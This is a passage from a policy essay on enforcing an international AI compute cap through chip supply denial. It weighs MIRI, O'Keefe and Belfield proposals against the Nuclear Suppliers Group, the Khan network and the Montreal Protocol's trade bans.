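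The draft relies on more than trade. Its first article gives only members the right to own or operate potentially dangerous AI chips, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, if a state moves towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then conduct cyber operations, and finally seize or disable its hardware. Those measures could reach chips that a non-party already owns, but they would bring a confrontation that might become a war.

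Few proposals for AI agreements make chip supply depend on joining. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate, three include export controls on AI chips, two on chipmaking equipment and one on other chips. One restricts cloud access for non-parties. By contrast, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations. The MIRI draft is the only one that controls other chips and the only one the table counts as restricting cloud access. However, Scher and colleagues make the ban on renting optional, so by default non-parties could still rent chips that inspectors supervise.

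The tally probably understates support for denial. Koopmanschap and Barten left out works that mainly discuss institutions, and the proposals by Trager, O'Keefe and Belfield are not among the eight. Half of the eight focus on verification and are not complete agreements. Even so, the tally lists no export controls for either of the two proposals with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, although denial is most likely to work when the cap is high.

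### What joiners would receive

In all four proposals, members keep their access to chips or to each other's markets, and outsiders risk losing it. O'Keefe and the MIRI researchers would add further benefits, which can make up for imperfect denial. In the earlier example, a state that could still obtain half the value of open supply was better off outside by 2.5. To make joining worthwhile, members could tighten the denial or offer the state benefits worth more than 2.5.

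O'Keefe suggests subsidised access to advanced models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for domestic expertise, and cash. He wants recipients to take the lead in choosing what they receive, partly because some governments in the Global South feel that earlier programmes for sharing nuclear technology fell short of their promises. China may also offer aid with fewer conditions.

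Benefits offered for joining can undermine the denial of chips to non-members. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept shared chips and model weights, then leave with both. This is a reason to prefer benefits that members can withdraw. Members can close a state's account on a data centre abroad more easily than they can recover chips from a warehouse in its capital.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team mostly proposes benefits that members can withdraw, such as access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Wealthier members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. The founders would also bear much of the early cost of monitoring, when a few members would have to pay for watching many outsiders. For states that still refuse to join, the team proposes bans on their AI services, economic sanctions and visa restrictions.

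### Coalitions with and without China

The case for a joint coalition starts with how soon others would catch up if the leading developers paused. In 2025 Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated that if the United States paused alone, it might take around six months for a Chinese company to catch up. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. The researchers also argue that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on one or both of these powers for trade and technology, so nearly all of them would join. In their view, those that did not would have few chips and no realistic way to make more.

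The supply side of this argument is strong. The claim that nearly every state would give in is a forecast about diplomacy, and Scher and colleagues themselves expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other strong states to join only if it suits their security and economic interests. A lead of a couple of years is also short if supply denial starts late.

Belfield thinks China is more likely to be outside his agreement than in it. He cites the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger about the existing chip controls, and American and allied fears of espionage. His agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which he contrasts with export controls that cut off its entire supply. O'Keefe's coalition would start with the allies because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. But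 he leaves open whether only democracies may join, and he says his plan would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside.

A Chinese chip industry also affects every other state's decision about whether to join. The importer in the example no longer gains from joining once other suppliers can provide a third of the value of open supply. If Chinese companies had enough spare chips to offer that much, the allies could enforce their own denial perfectly and still fail to persuade the importer to join. The allies would have to make membership less burdensome or add benefits, and China could respond with a better offer.

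Bringing China in also has drawbacks. Under Article VI, China would be a member with a presumption of approval for AI chips, so the United States would give up its policy of withholding the best ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI. Inspectors would watch how China used the chips, but they could not stop China from expelling them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that a state that leaves must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to comply, and it would have more chips than if the allies had refused to sell from the start.

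The joint coalition still looks better for prevention, because China already has enough chips to exceed any of the proposed caps. An allied embargo cannot remove those chips, but the joint coalition would at least put them under inspection. The allies may be able to pressure smaller importers without China's help for as long as Chinese manufacturers have few chips to export.

### Old chips and a fixed cap

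Belfield argues that states would find it hard to stockpile state-of-the-art chips before denial begins, because new generations make them out of date within months or years. A company that cannot keep buying new chips will therefore fall behind.

This holds for a race in which the largest training runs keep growing. Belfield thought in 2024 that the largest run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. A state with 200,000 H100s, each delivering 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, would need almost 32 years for a run of that size. But the same chips would exceed a fixed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days, and because the cap doesn't rise, they could do so in 2030 as easily as in 2024.

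The cost of running old chips would not protect the cap either. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that each H100 uses about one kilowatt. At that rate, a 100-day run on 116,000 H100s would use around 280 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $28 million at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Older chips that used three times as much power for the same work would raise the bill to about $84 million. That might ruin a commercial cloud provider competing with rivals on newer hardware, but a government that wanted to break the cap could afford it.

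Obsolescence is more useful as a source of pressure, because a state's companies lose customers when their chips cost more to run than everyone else's. A cap would weaken this effect too. Members' models would stop growing, and the MIRI draft would allow chip production to be limited to replacement and modest expansion. An outsider with old chips would then fall behind more slowly than in the uncapped race Belfield had in mind.

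Members' retired chips are another problem, because a chip that is obsolete in a member's data centre could still help a non-party exceed the cap. The MIRI draft therefore treats broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones until the technical agency has certified their destruction, and it bans the resale of their parts without permission.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team also counts on wear to shrink a non-party's stock, but it gives no failure rate. Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at "typically only a few years", but that could describe when owners replace their chips rather than when the chips fail. A data centre that replaces its H100s after four years may remove thousands that still work.

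The table uses assumed loss rates to estimate the size of the effect for the state described earlier, with 500,000 H100s and no new supply. If chips fail at a constant rate, an average life of about four and a half years corresponds to an annual loss of 20 per cent.

| Annual loss | Chips lost during a 100-day run | Years until the stock is too small for a 100-day run at 10²⁷ FLOP | Years until it is too small at 10²⁴ FLOP |
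|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 14 | 79 |
| 20% | 6% | 6.5 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 17% | 2 | 12 |

Even if half the chips failed every year, a state that started straight away would lose only a sixth of them during a 100-day run. With a high cap and rapid failure, if members kept the denial in place for two years, the state could no longer finish the run in 100 days, although it could still finish more slowly. With a low cap, reaching that point would take more than a decade even in the most favourable row.

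A state that planned ahead could make its stock of chips last longer. It could take parts from failed machines to repair others and, if most of the wear comes from use, keep the chips switched off until it was ready to train.

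## The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Since the 1970s, governments that export nuclear technology have tried to keep it from states that might use it to build bombs. They coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association whose members agree on which goods need an export licence and what conditions buyers must accept. The group listed 48 member governments in a May 2026 presentation (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). It is a close precedent for chip denial because its members include rival powers as well as allies.

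The group supports the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which five members may keep nuclear weapons and all the others renounce them. Article III.2 forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material (quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

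### Eighteen years to agree on one condition

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards, partly because the two governments had agreed on the transfer before the IAEA existed. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to reconstruct how the suppliers responded. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union to talks. France had not joined the NPT and did not want the treaty to determine its exports.

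The seven quickly agreed on a list of goods and on most of the conditions for selling them. They disagreed about whether a buyer had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, known as full-scope safeguards, or only on what it imported. Without full-scope safeguards, a state could run an imported reactor under inspection and use a home-built one for weapons. In 1975 British officials thought that four of the seven favoured full-scope safeguards and that two more would accept them if France did. France refused because it considered a link to the NPT discriminatory.

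The group published its guidelines in 1978 without the condition, and held no full meeting between then and 1991. France was one reason for the gap. Another was that the Carter administration had turned its attention to reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel, and moved that debate to another forum. The administration did persuade France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan.

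The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme revived the group. Iraq belonged to the NPT, but it had bought uncontrolled industrial goods and used them to make goods on the group's list. In 1992 the members finally adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply and added a second list for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

The nuclear suppliers took 18 years from India's test to adopt the condition, though most of them had wanted it almost from the start. By then, they gave up little by accepting it. Stewart notes that the United States, Germany and others already applied it under national policy, and France was about to join the NPT. This is not an encouraging precedent for chip suppliers, who would have to agree while refusing sales still meant losing a great deal of business.

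### How the group controls a sale

The IAEA publishes the group's rules in two parts as INFCIRC/254. Part 1 appears in full in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), and Part 2 in its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019). Newer editions of both parts came out in April 2026.

| | Part 1: Trigger List | Part 2: Dual-Use List |
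|---|---|---|
| Goods | Nuclear material, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and equipment made specially for them | Industrial goods that could make a major contribution to a weapons programme |
| What the buyer must provide | Full-scope safeguards, a government promise not to make explosives, physical protection and assurances about resale | A statement of how and where it will use the goods, and an assurance that neither they nor copies will serve a weapon or an uninspected nuclear facility |
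| First published | 1978 | 1992 |

A company that wants to export a machine tool on the Dual-Use List applies to its own government, because the group issues no licences. Officials ask the buyer for the required statement and assurance. They also consider whether the machine suits the declared purpose, whether the buyer has a history of illegal purchases, and whether its country has uninspected nuclear facilities.

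If a member government refuses an export application, it notifies the other members. Another member that receives an application for the same sale must consult the refusing government before approving it. Specialists call this the no-undercut rule, although the second government may still approve the sale after consulting.

In the earlier example of a forbidden sale, a supplier was most tempted to sell when it thought a rival would do so anyway. The notification system reduces that suspicion, because each government learns what the others have refused. But the sale remains just as profitable, and the system does not fine or expel a government that undercuts the rest.

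In 2004 the group added a catch-all control, which obliges members to require a licence even for goods on neither list if the buyer may intend them for a nuclear explosive. This closes the loophole that Iraq had used, but only when somebody suspects the buyer, because officials have no reason to stop an order for ordinary steel from a front company they have never heard of.

Members apply stricter rules to enrichment, which increases the share of uranium-235 in uranium. The same plant can make reactor fuel or, if it runs longer, bomb material. In 2011 the group agreed not to authorise sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states outside the NPT (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies*, 2011). Even an eligible buyer should give a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent.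 Suppliers should also try to design the plant so that it cannot exceed that level, and deliver it in a form the buyer cannot copy.

The 20 per cent limit is the part of the guidelines most like a compute cap. It allows a state to own a machine with both safe and dangerous uses, but restricts how far the state may run it. The guidelines back the buyer's promise with inspections and, where possible, the design of the equipment, much as Belfield's third phase would do for chips.

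None of these rules is legally binding. Members commit to apply the guidelines through their national laws, and the group has no mechanism for limiting supply, according to its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019). The group also has no formal secretariat or general budget. It decides by consensus, so any one of the 48 governments can block a change to the guidelines.

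### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

India never joined the NPT, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. From 1992, the group's condition of full-scope safeguards should have closed the nuclear market to India almost completely. The United States then decided it wanted India as a partner. In September 2008, after three years of discussion, the group agreed by consensus to let members sell India nuclear goods for its inspected civilian facilities.

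In return, India separated its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, accepted safeguards on the civilian ones, tightened its export controls and promised to continue its moratorium on testing, according to the group's account in the IAEA circular. But it kept its weapons and its uninspected military facilities. Critics objected that imported fuel for civilian reactors would leave more of India's own uranium for bombs.

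There is a reasonable defence of the exemption, since it put more of India's industry under inspection than decades of denial had done. As a precedent for pressure it is still damaging, because India gained access to the market without joining the treaty. An outsider that foresees such an exemption has less reason to give in. With the values V = 15 and R = 10 used earlier, a state that obtains nothing today but sees a 40 per cent chance of full supply as a non-party can expect 6 from staying out, against 5 from joining. (This ignores the wait, which in India's case lasted 34 years from its first test.)

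India is not a member of the group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that India and Pakistan both applied and that members rejected them because neither is a party to the NPT.

China's reactor sales to Pakistan exploited a provision for old contracts. Paragraph 4(c) of the Part 1 guidelines, reproduced in the 2016 IAEA circular, applies the condition of full-scope safeguards to a late joiner only for agreements it makes after joining. China joined on 27 May 2004. It had already built one reactor for Pakistan at Chashma and signed a contract for a second a few weeks earlier.

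Few governments disputed the first two Chashma reactors. China then supplied two more there, which started up in 2016 and 2017, and two much larger ones near Karachi, in 2021 and 2022. China argued that an older cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered these later sales, but the United States maintained that the third and fourth Chashma reactors went beyond what China had declared when it joined the group. The group had no court to settle the dispute or penalties to impose, so China went ahead. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, which limits the harm, but Pakistan's military facilities remain uninspected.

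An agreement on chips would face the same problem on a larger scale. If it exempted contracts signed before a supplier joined, every supplier would have an incentive to sign vague long-term contracts before joining. Negotiators could reduce the damage by listing the exempt contracts with quantities and an end date. Both exceptions arose because a great power wanted to supply a partner, and negotiators would find that political motive harder to remove.

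### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. These spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Khan passed Urenco designs to Pakistan in 1974 and returned home in 1975. By 1977 he was buying parts across Europe from companies he knew as Urenco suppliers. Stewart dates Pakistan's first working centrifuges to 1978.

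Most of what Khan bought was not on any control list, including inverters, which regulate the speed of electric motors. Inverters are common in industry, but centrifuges need ones that run at an unusually high frequency. Britain learned in 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for these. In October 1978, a British trade official was still expressing misgivings about export controls because he feared they would harm ordinary trade.

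Since the suppliers had stopped meeting, Britain had to approach other governments separately. Its officials listed five countries that they believed made suitable inverters and six that might. A third list covered places that could make them if they wished, including Pakistan, India, China and the Soviet Union. The officials decided not to approach anyone on that list. Some governments adopted controls over the following years, but Stewart describes the result as slow and very uneven. He thinks the group would probably have coordinated the controls if it had kept meeting. That is plausible, but the group would have had little time to act before Pakistan's first centrifuges were running.

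Khan later turned his buying network into a business that sold to other states. It organised a centrifuge programme for Libya through trading companies in Dubai, a workshop in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts, and suppliers in countries including Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa. The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the other three belonged to it. The network divided the work so that a single company might see only an order for tubes or motors, with a harmless destination on the paperwork.

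The no-undercut rule did not help, because it applies only after one government has refused a sale, and the network avoided asking governments for permission. Intelligence services stopped the trade. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship, the *BBC China*, that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. The suppliers adopted their catch-all control in 2004.

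IAEA inspectors reported in 2004 that Libya had received 20 complete early-model centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and had ordered 10,000 of a more powerful model. It never received the rotors needed to complete those. By a common rule of thumb, enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes about 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. An early-model centrifuge does about two units a year, so even if all 220 had worked perfectly, they would have needed more than 11 years to make material for one bomb. The full order of 10,000 could have made enough for about ten bombs a year.

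A small part of an order is more useful with chips than with centrifuges. Suppose a state orders a million H100s and receives only 22,000, about the same share as Libya's 220 centrifuges were of its order. Under the earlier assumptions, it could exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 months and one of 10²⁵ in a little over five days. The chips would also arrive in working order, whereas Libya's crates of centrifuge parts were useless without the missing rotors.

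### Whether the controls slowed anyone down

R. Scott Kemp, an engineer who studies nuclear policy, thinks policymakers place far too much faith in supply controls. His 2014 paper, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, reviews the history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries, many of which built working machines without foreign supply. Kemp argues that a basic centrifuge uses 1960s technology and that a small team of competent engineers can develop one with ordinary workshop tools. If he is right, controls mostly affect states that choose to import, and the number of nuclear powers has stayed low because most governments do not want the bomb.

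Other studies attribute a larger effect to supply restrictions. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that, in the second half of the twentieth century, states that received sensitive help, such as enrichment or reprocessing technology, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states that did not. Lisa Langdon Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) argues that supply controls work largely by slowing programmes, which gives governments more time to change course.

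According to the political scientist Jacques Hymans, successful nuclear weapons projects that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and later ones about 17. The suppliers' controls date from the same period as the slowdown, so they could explain it. Hymans mostly blames bad management, because many of the later projects belonged to governments that interfered with their own scientists. Only a handful of the later projects succeeded, which is too few to tell the two explanations apart from the averages.

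Kemp's critics can point to Libya, which had money, a supplier of designs and several years, but still had no working enrichment plant. Many of the successes in his history were in industrial countries with far more engineers. Kemp's supporters can reply that Libya is a poor test because it tried to buy a complete programme and barely attempted to develop one. They can also question Kroenig's comparison, since suppliers may have chosen to help the states most likely to succeed anyway. Pakistan's case partly supports each side, because it had centrifuges running within a few years but used foreign designs and European parts.

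The evidence for delay seems to me strongest for states that could not make the equipment themselves, and weak for the rest. Almost every state is in the first group when it comes to chips. Nobody has shown that a small team with workshop tools can produce a modern AI chip, and Belfield points out that the industry took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Kemp's main objection therefore applies much less to chipmaking, although it does not address finished chips that a state buys through a front company.

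In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the regime as collusion between two powerful rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. Each could have gained by letting its own friends have the bomb, but both preferred a world in which few other states had it, so each was willing to restrain its own side as long as the other did the same.

Their explanation fits the fact that the Soviet Union was one of the seven founders, and it helps explain the later exceptions. In 2008 the United States valued its partnership with India more than the uniform rule, and China made a similar choice over Pakistan. The explanation also suggests that the suppliers' rules were more a result of the great powers' agreement than a cause of it. Kemp and his critics could both accept this, because superpower pressure acts on a government's wish for the bomb,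 which is separate from its ability to build centrifuges. A similar chip agreement would need the United States and China to fear outsiders' large models more than they valued customers and allies.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

Belfield argues that the supply of AI chips should be easier to control than that of dual-use nuclear goods, because many steps in making the chips have far fewer manufacturers. In the inverter case, Britain had to consider more than twenty possible sources of one fairly ordinary device, whereas a coalition that wanted to stop sales of EUV machines would need to persuade only the Dutch government.

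That advantage applies to manufacturers, but distributors, server builders and data centres can all resell finished chips. A smuggler could therefore approach many more companies than the chipmakers alone. Much of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trouble came from traders and small workshops, including some in member states.

The civilian market for chips is also far larger than the nuclear one. EurAsian Times' *China’s “Nuclear Veto” Remains India’s Greatest NSG Obstacle* puts the nuclear trade that the group's members govern at about $40 billion a year. At the MIRI draft's price, that would buy about 1.3 million H100s, less than a tenth of the world stock that Epoch AI estimated in January 2026. Most chips in that stock do work that no compute cap would forbid. Licensing officers would have to find a few dangerous purchases among millions of harmless ones, and companies would lobby hard against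 any delay.

The nuclear guidelines handle part of this problem by separating specialised goods from dual-use ones. An AI chip fits neither category well. It is essential to a forbidden training run, as a centrifuge is to enrichment, but hospitals and online shops use the same chip. The guidelines also exempt small quantities, such as up to 500 kilograms of natural uranium a year for each recipient country. A similar exemption for chips would become a loophole under a low cap, as would Belfield's exemption for small purchases.

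Chips also change faster than the group updates its rules. Members agree on changes to the lists each year, but the IAEA publishes the official version only every three years, and each government may wait for that version before acting. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, decisions from 2023 reached the official documents in April 2026. A full review of the lists lasted from 2010 to 2013 and produced 54 amendments.

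A three-year delay is tolerable for centrifuge parts because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink each year. It would be much too long for chips, because even a sixfold annual gain from better algorithms would cut the number of chips needed for a given capability more than 200-fold in three years. A chip group would have to revise its lists several times as fast as the nuclear group, and requiring consensus among 48 governments would make that difficult.

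Remote use creates a gap that hardly arises with nuclear goods. Under Part 2, a buyer states where it will use the goods. A data centre could answer truthfully, keep all its chips in the declared building, and still rent them to a developer in a state under denial. A country can similarly buy enriched fuel without owning an enrichment plant, but the fuel has to arrive as a physical object that inspectors can count, whereas a trained model can leave the data centre over a network.

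The group could also rely on an existing inspectorate, the IAEA, which was founded in 1957. When suppliers made full-scope safeguards a condition of sale in 1992, buyers knew what they had to sign and who would inspect them. Even so, Belfield notes that the agency took about thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement. Chip suppliers have no comparable agency to name in a contract. Chip inspectors would also have to establish what the chips had computed, not just whether they were still there.

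For a compute cap, I would copy the group's notifications of refusals and its consultations between suppliers, both of which governments could start without a treaty. The group's record gives much less support to the idea that licensing alone could stop a determined state. Its members had decades, an established inspectorate and goods that were useless until someone assembled them, and they still missed much of Khan's trade.

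### The complaint that suppliers run a cartel

States outside the group have long complained that a club of rich exporters decides who may have advanced technology. The suppliers worried about this complaint from the beginning. In the 1970s they tried to keep their meetings secret, and France argued against holding more, partly because outsiders would think the suppliers were ganging up on them. Stewart recounts that when Britain proposed controls on centrifuge parts in 1981, it took the proposal to a committee of NPT members because that committee had a wider membership than the group, and developing countries were less likely to call it a club of "haves and have-nots".

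The group replies in the IAEA circular that its controls support peaceful trade by making suppliers confident enough to sell. Most members are major importers and have to give the same assurances as outsiders. The group also claims that members have refused few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. It gives no figures and its meetings are confidential, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

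The deeper complaint is that five NPT members may keep the weapons that the other members must renounce, and treating importers equally does not answer it. Export controls can preserve the advantage of the states that write them even while reducing the danger of nuclear war. British documents from 1975 list protecting Britain's status as a nuclear-weapon state among its aims in the talks. When the dual-use rules were being discussed in the early 1990s, the Ministry of Defence worried that they might obstruct purchases for Britain's own bombs.

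A compute cap could be fairer than the nuclear arrangement in one respect, because it could also bind the suppliers. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would face the same training limit as everyone else, so they would not be denying others a capability they kept for themselves. But they would keep their chip industries and an outsized share of the votes. Proposals that let approved states train large models and deny chips to the rest are closer to the nuclear arrangement and would cause similar resentment.

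Suppliers could offer importers a seat in the group that sets the rules. In 1975, the nuclear suppliers discussed offering seats to developing countries that were customers, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. A seat would give importers a say in the restrictions they face. But if the group decided by consensus, each importer could also veto tighter ones.

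## The Montreal Protocol's trade bans against non-parties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 included trade bans against non-parties, but any state could join. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, decide who may join, which is partly why outsiders call it a cartel. The protocol protects the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, blow insulating foam and clean electronic circuits.

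Members first agreed to halve their production and consumption of the five main CFCs by 1998 and to freeze both for three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. At later meetings, they agreed to phase out all of these chemicals. Rich members had to stop producing and consuming halons by the end of 1993 and the main CFCs by the end of 1995, while developing countries had until 2010, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

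### What Article 4 forbids

Article 4 governs trade with non-parties. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* gives the original wording. The table shows the rules for the main CFCs and halons.

| Trade with non-parties | Rule in the 1987 treaty | What members did |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | Ban within a year of the treaty's start | Banned them from 1990 |
| Exports of the chemicals | Ban from 1993, for developing-country members only | Extended the ban to all members |
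| Imports of products that contain them | List the products within three years, then ban them within another year | Listed six groups, including refrigerators and aerosols, with effect from May 1992 |
| Imports of products made with them | Decide within five years whether a ban is feasible | Decided in 1993 that it was not |
| Exports of technology to make or use them | Discourage them and give no new subsidies | Kept the rule |

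The original treaty let rich members keep exporting to non-parties, but from 1993 those exports would count against their own quotas. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and members could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. Suppose a member may consume 100 tonnes, produces 120 and exports 30. If it exports to another member, its consumption is 90 tonnes and it complies, but if it exports to a non-party, its consumption is 120 and it is in breach. (The example ignores the separate limit on production.) An agreement that limited each member's stock of AI chips could copy this by continuing to count any chips the member sold to a non-party, so that each forbidden sale would use up part of the seller's own allowance.

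Paragraph 8 of Article 4 exempts a non-party if it has submitted data showing that it fully complies with the limits and with Article 4, and a meeting of the members finds that it does. The non-party therefore has to cut its use and stop trading with other non-parties. The exemption originally only let members buy from such a state, but the amended text published by UNEP also lets them sell to it. A similar clause for chips would suit Taiwan if it could not sign a compute cap.

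Members of the treaty can also update its limits faster than the nuclear suppliers can update theirs. They can use an "adjustment" to tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member six months after they adopt it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A state that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. By 1997, 163 states had ratified the protocol, but only 72 had ratified its 1992 amendment. A compute cap that members must keep lowering as algorithms improve would work much better with adjustments than with amendments.

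### How a trade ban can tip states into joining

According to Duncan Brack, who has written on the treaty's trade rules, negotiators later disagreed about whether the trade measures were mainly meant to bring as many states as possible into the treaty or to stop CFC production from moving to states outside it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that the ban created a tipping point. When few states belong, joining would cut a state off from most of its trading partners. Once most states belong, it would lose most of its partners by staying out.

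The earlier model of joining needs one change to show this, because Article 4 also stops members from trading with outsiders. Let m be the share of the world market inside the treaty. A member gets mV and pays R, while a non-party gets (1 − m)V. Joining pays when

m > 1/2 + R/(2V).

With V = 15 and R = 10, the tipping point is 83 per cent of the market. If other members pay the state 6 to join, its net cost of joining falls from 10 to 4 and the tipping point drops to 63 per cent. Payments and trade bans therefore work together, since payments bring in enough states that the rest join to avoid the ban.

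A chip coalition might start above its tipping point, because the United States and its allies control nearly all of the supply. If it copied the two-way ban, the ban on imports would deprive a rival chip industry of customers but make membership less attractive. In this example, if members could still buy chips from outsiders, the coalition could keep importers as members until outsiders supplied a third of the market. If members also had to refuse outsiders' chips, that limit would fall to a sixth.

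Barrett and Dannenberg tested two ways of linking trade to a public good in a laboratory experiment. One let any single player impose the link, and the other required enough votes to pass the tipping point. Groups attempted the link less often under the vote requirement, but they were more likely to coordinate successfully and did better overall. The Montreal Protocol also set a threshold, since it could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven states with two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances.

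Their theoretical model also allows outsiders to retaliate with tariffs, which Nordhaus's climate club rules out. Retaliation makes it more likely that staying out is each state's best choice whatever the others do. Chip suppliers would have to expect retaliation from any large economy they cut off.

### Why states joined

By 1997 only 24 states remained outside the protocol. They had about 120 million people in total and included no significant producer or consumer of CFCs. Barrett claims that members never had to impose the trade restrictions because the threat was enough. The import ban did begin in 1990, while several important countries were still outside, but the general export ban did not start until 1993, when most of those countries had joined.

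South Korea is the best evidence that the bans mattered. Its factories supplied 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put the cost of switching away from them far above the aid it could expect. But South Korea still joined the treaty in 1992. It had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers.

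The ban that threatened most of those electronics never took effect. Factories used CFCs to clean the circuits, but the finished goods did not contain them, and in 1993 the treaty's expert panel advised against banning such products because traces of the chemicals were expensive or impossible to detect. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose for goods made with AI would face the same detection problem. South Korea's decision suggests that even an impractical threat can work if the target cannot rule it out.

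India and China suggest that the bans were not enough. The treaty included Article 4 and a ten-year grace period for developing countries from the start, yet very few of them apart from Mexico joined before 1990. India and China said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. In 1990, members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. They set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. Membership then rose quickly. The OECD concludes that the trade measures alone could not persuade countries with home markets large enough to support self-sufficiency, which suggests that an attempt to pressure China over chips may also fail.

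The ten-year grace period made joining easier. China's consumption of the main CFCs and halons nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, and India's almost tripled, as the treaty allowed. A compute cap cannot offer a similar grace period, because a newcomer could use those ten years to train the models the cap forbids. *Who will win the ozone game?* calls the grace period a cause of instability even in the Montreal Protocol.

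The fund also led some countries to rapidly acquire factories for ozone-depleting chemicals to qualify for more compensation. States might likewise stockpile AI chips if they expected payment for giving them up.

Cheap substitutes further reduced the cost of joining. In 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, announced that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given appropriate incentives. Some replacements saved money. Texas Instruments cut its annual cleaning costs by more than $300,000 after redesigning how it made electronics. Barrett adds that the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make their replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Chipmakers have no comparable substitute to sell to a government that wants to train above the cap.

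CFC substitutes also changed what customers would buy. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. The treaty's ban on refrigerators from non-parties had not yet begun, so shifting demand probably explains more of these changes than the law does. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that for most countries the calculated benefits of action outweighed the costs, and that some influential states had reason to act alone.

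The best statistical evidence that the bans worked comes from Wagner (2016), who modelled ratification as a game in which governments decide in each period whether to join, and used ratification dates to estimate whether one country's decision hurried or delayed others. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, he found that early members caused others to join because of the trade restriction. This is consistent with a tipping point, but the fund and the new substitutes arrived in the same few years, so ratification dates alone cannot easily separate their effects from those of the bans. The OECD thought it impossible to say how much each factor contributed. The bans probably hurried export-dependent countries such as South Korea, but there is little reason to think they would have produced near-universal membership by themselves.

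### Smuggled CFCs and smuggled chips

Smuggling grew as rich countries stopped making CFCs. Owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners still needed the chemicals, and black-market supplies cost less than the alternatives. The OECD cites an estimate from *The Economist* that 20,000 tonnes a year were being smuggled in 1997. Smugglers could label new CFCs as recycled ones, which the limits did not cover, or divert shipments supposedly in transit to developing countries.

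The treaty could survive smuggling because damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions. According to the OECD, the combined consumption of the main CFCs and halons in the European Union and 19 other countries fell from about 1.15 million tonnes in 1986 to 263,000 in 1994. Smuggling at the estimated rate would offset little more than 2 per cent of that reduction, though the comparison is approximate because the OECD figures weight each chemical by the damage it does.

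A 2 per cent leak of AI chips could defeat a low compute cap. In the earlier comparison with Libya, about 20,000 H100s, or 2 per cent of an order for a million, were enough to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a week. A developer can pool smuggled chips and reuse them for one run after another, whereas smuggled CFCs ended up in thousands of separate machines.

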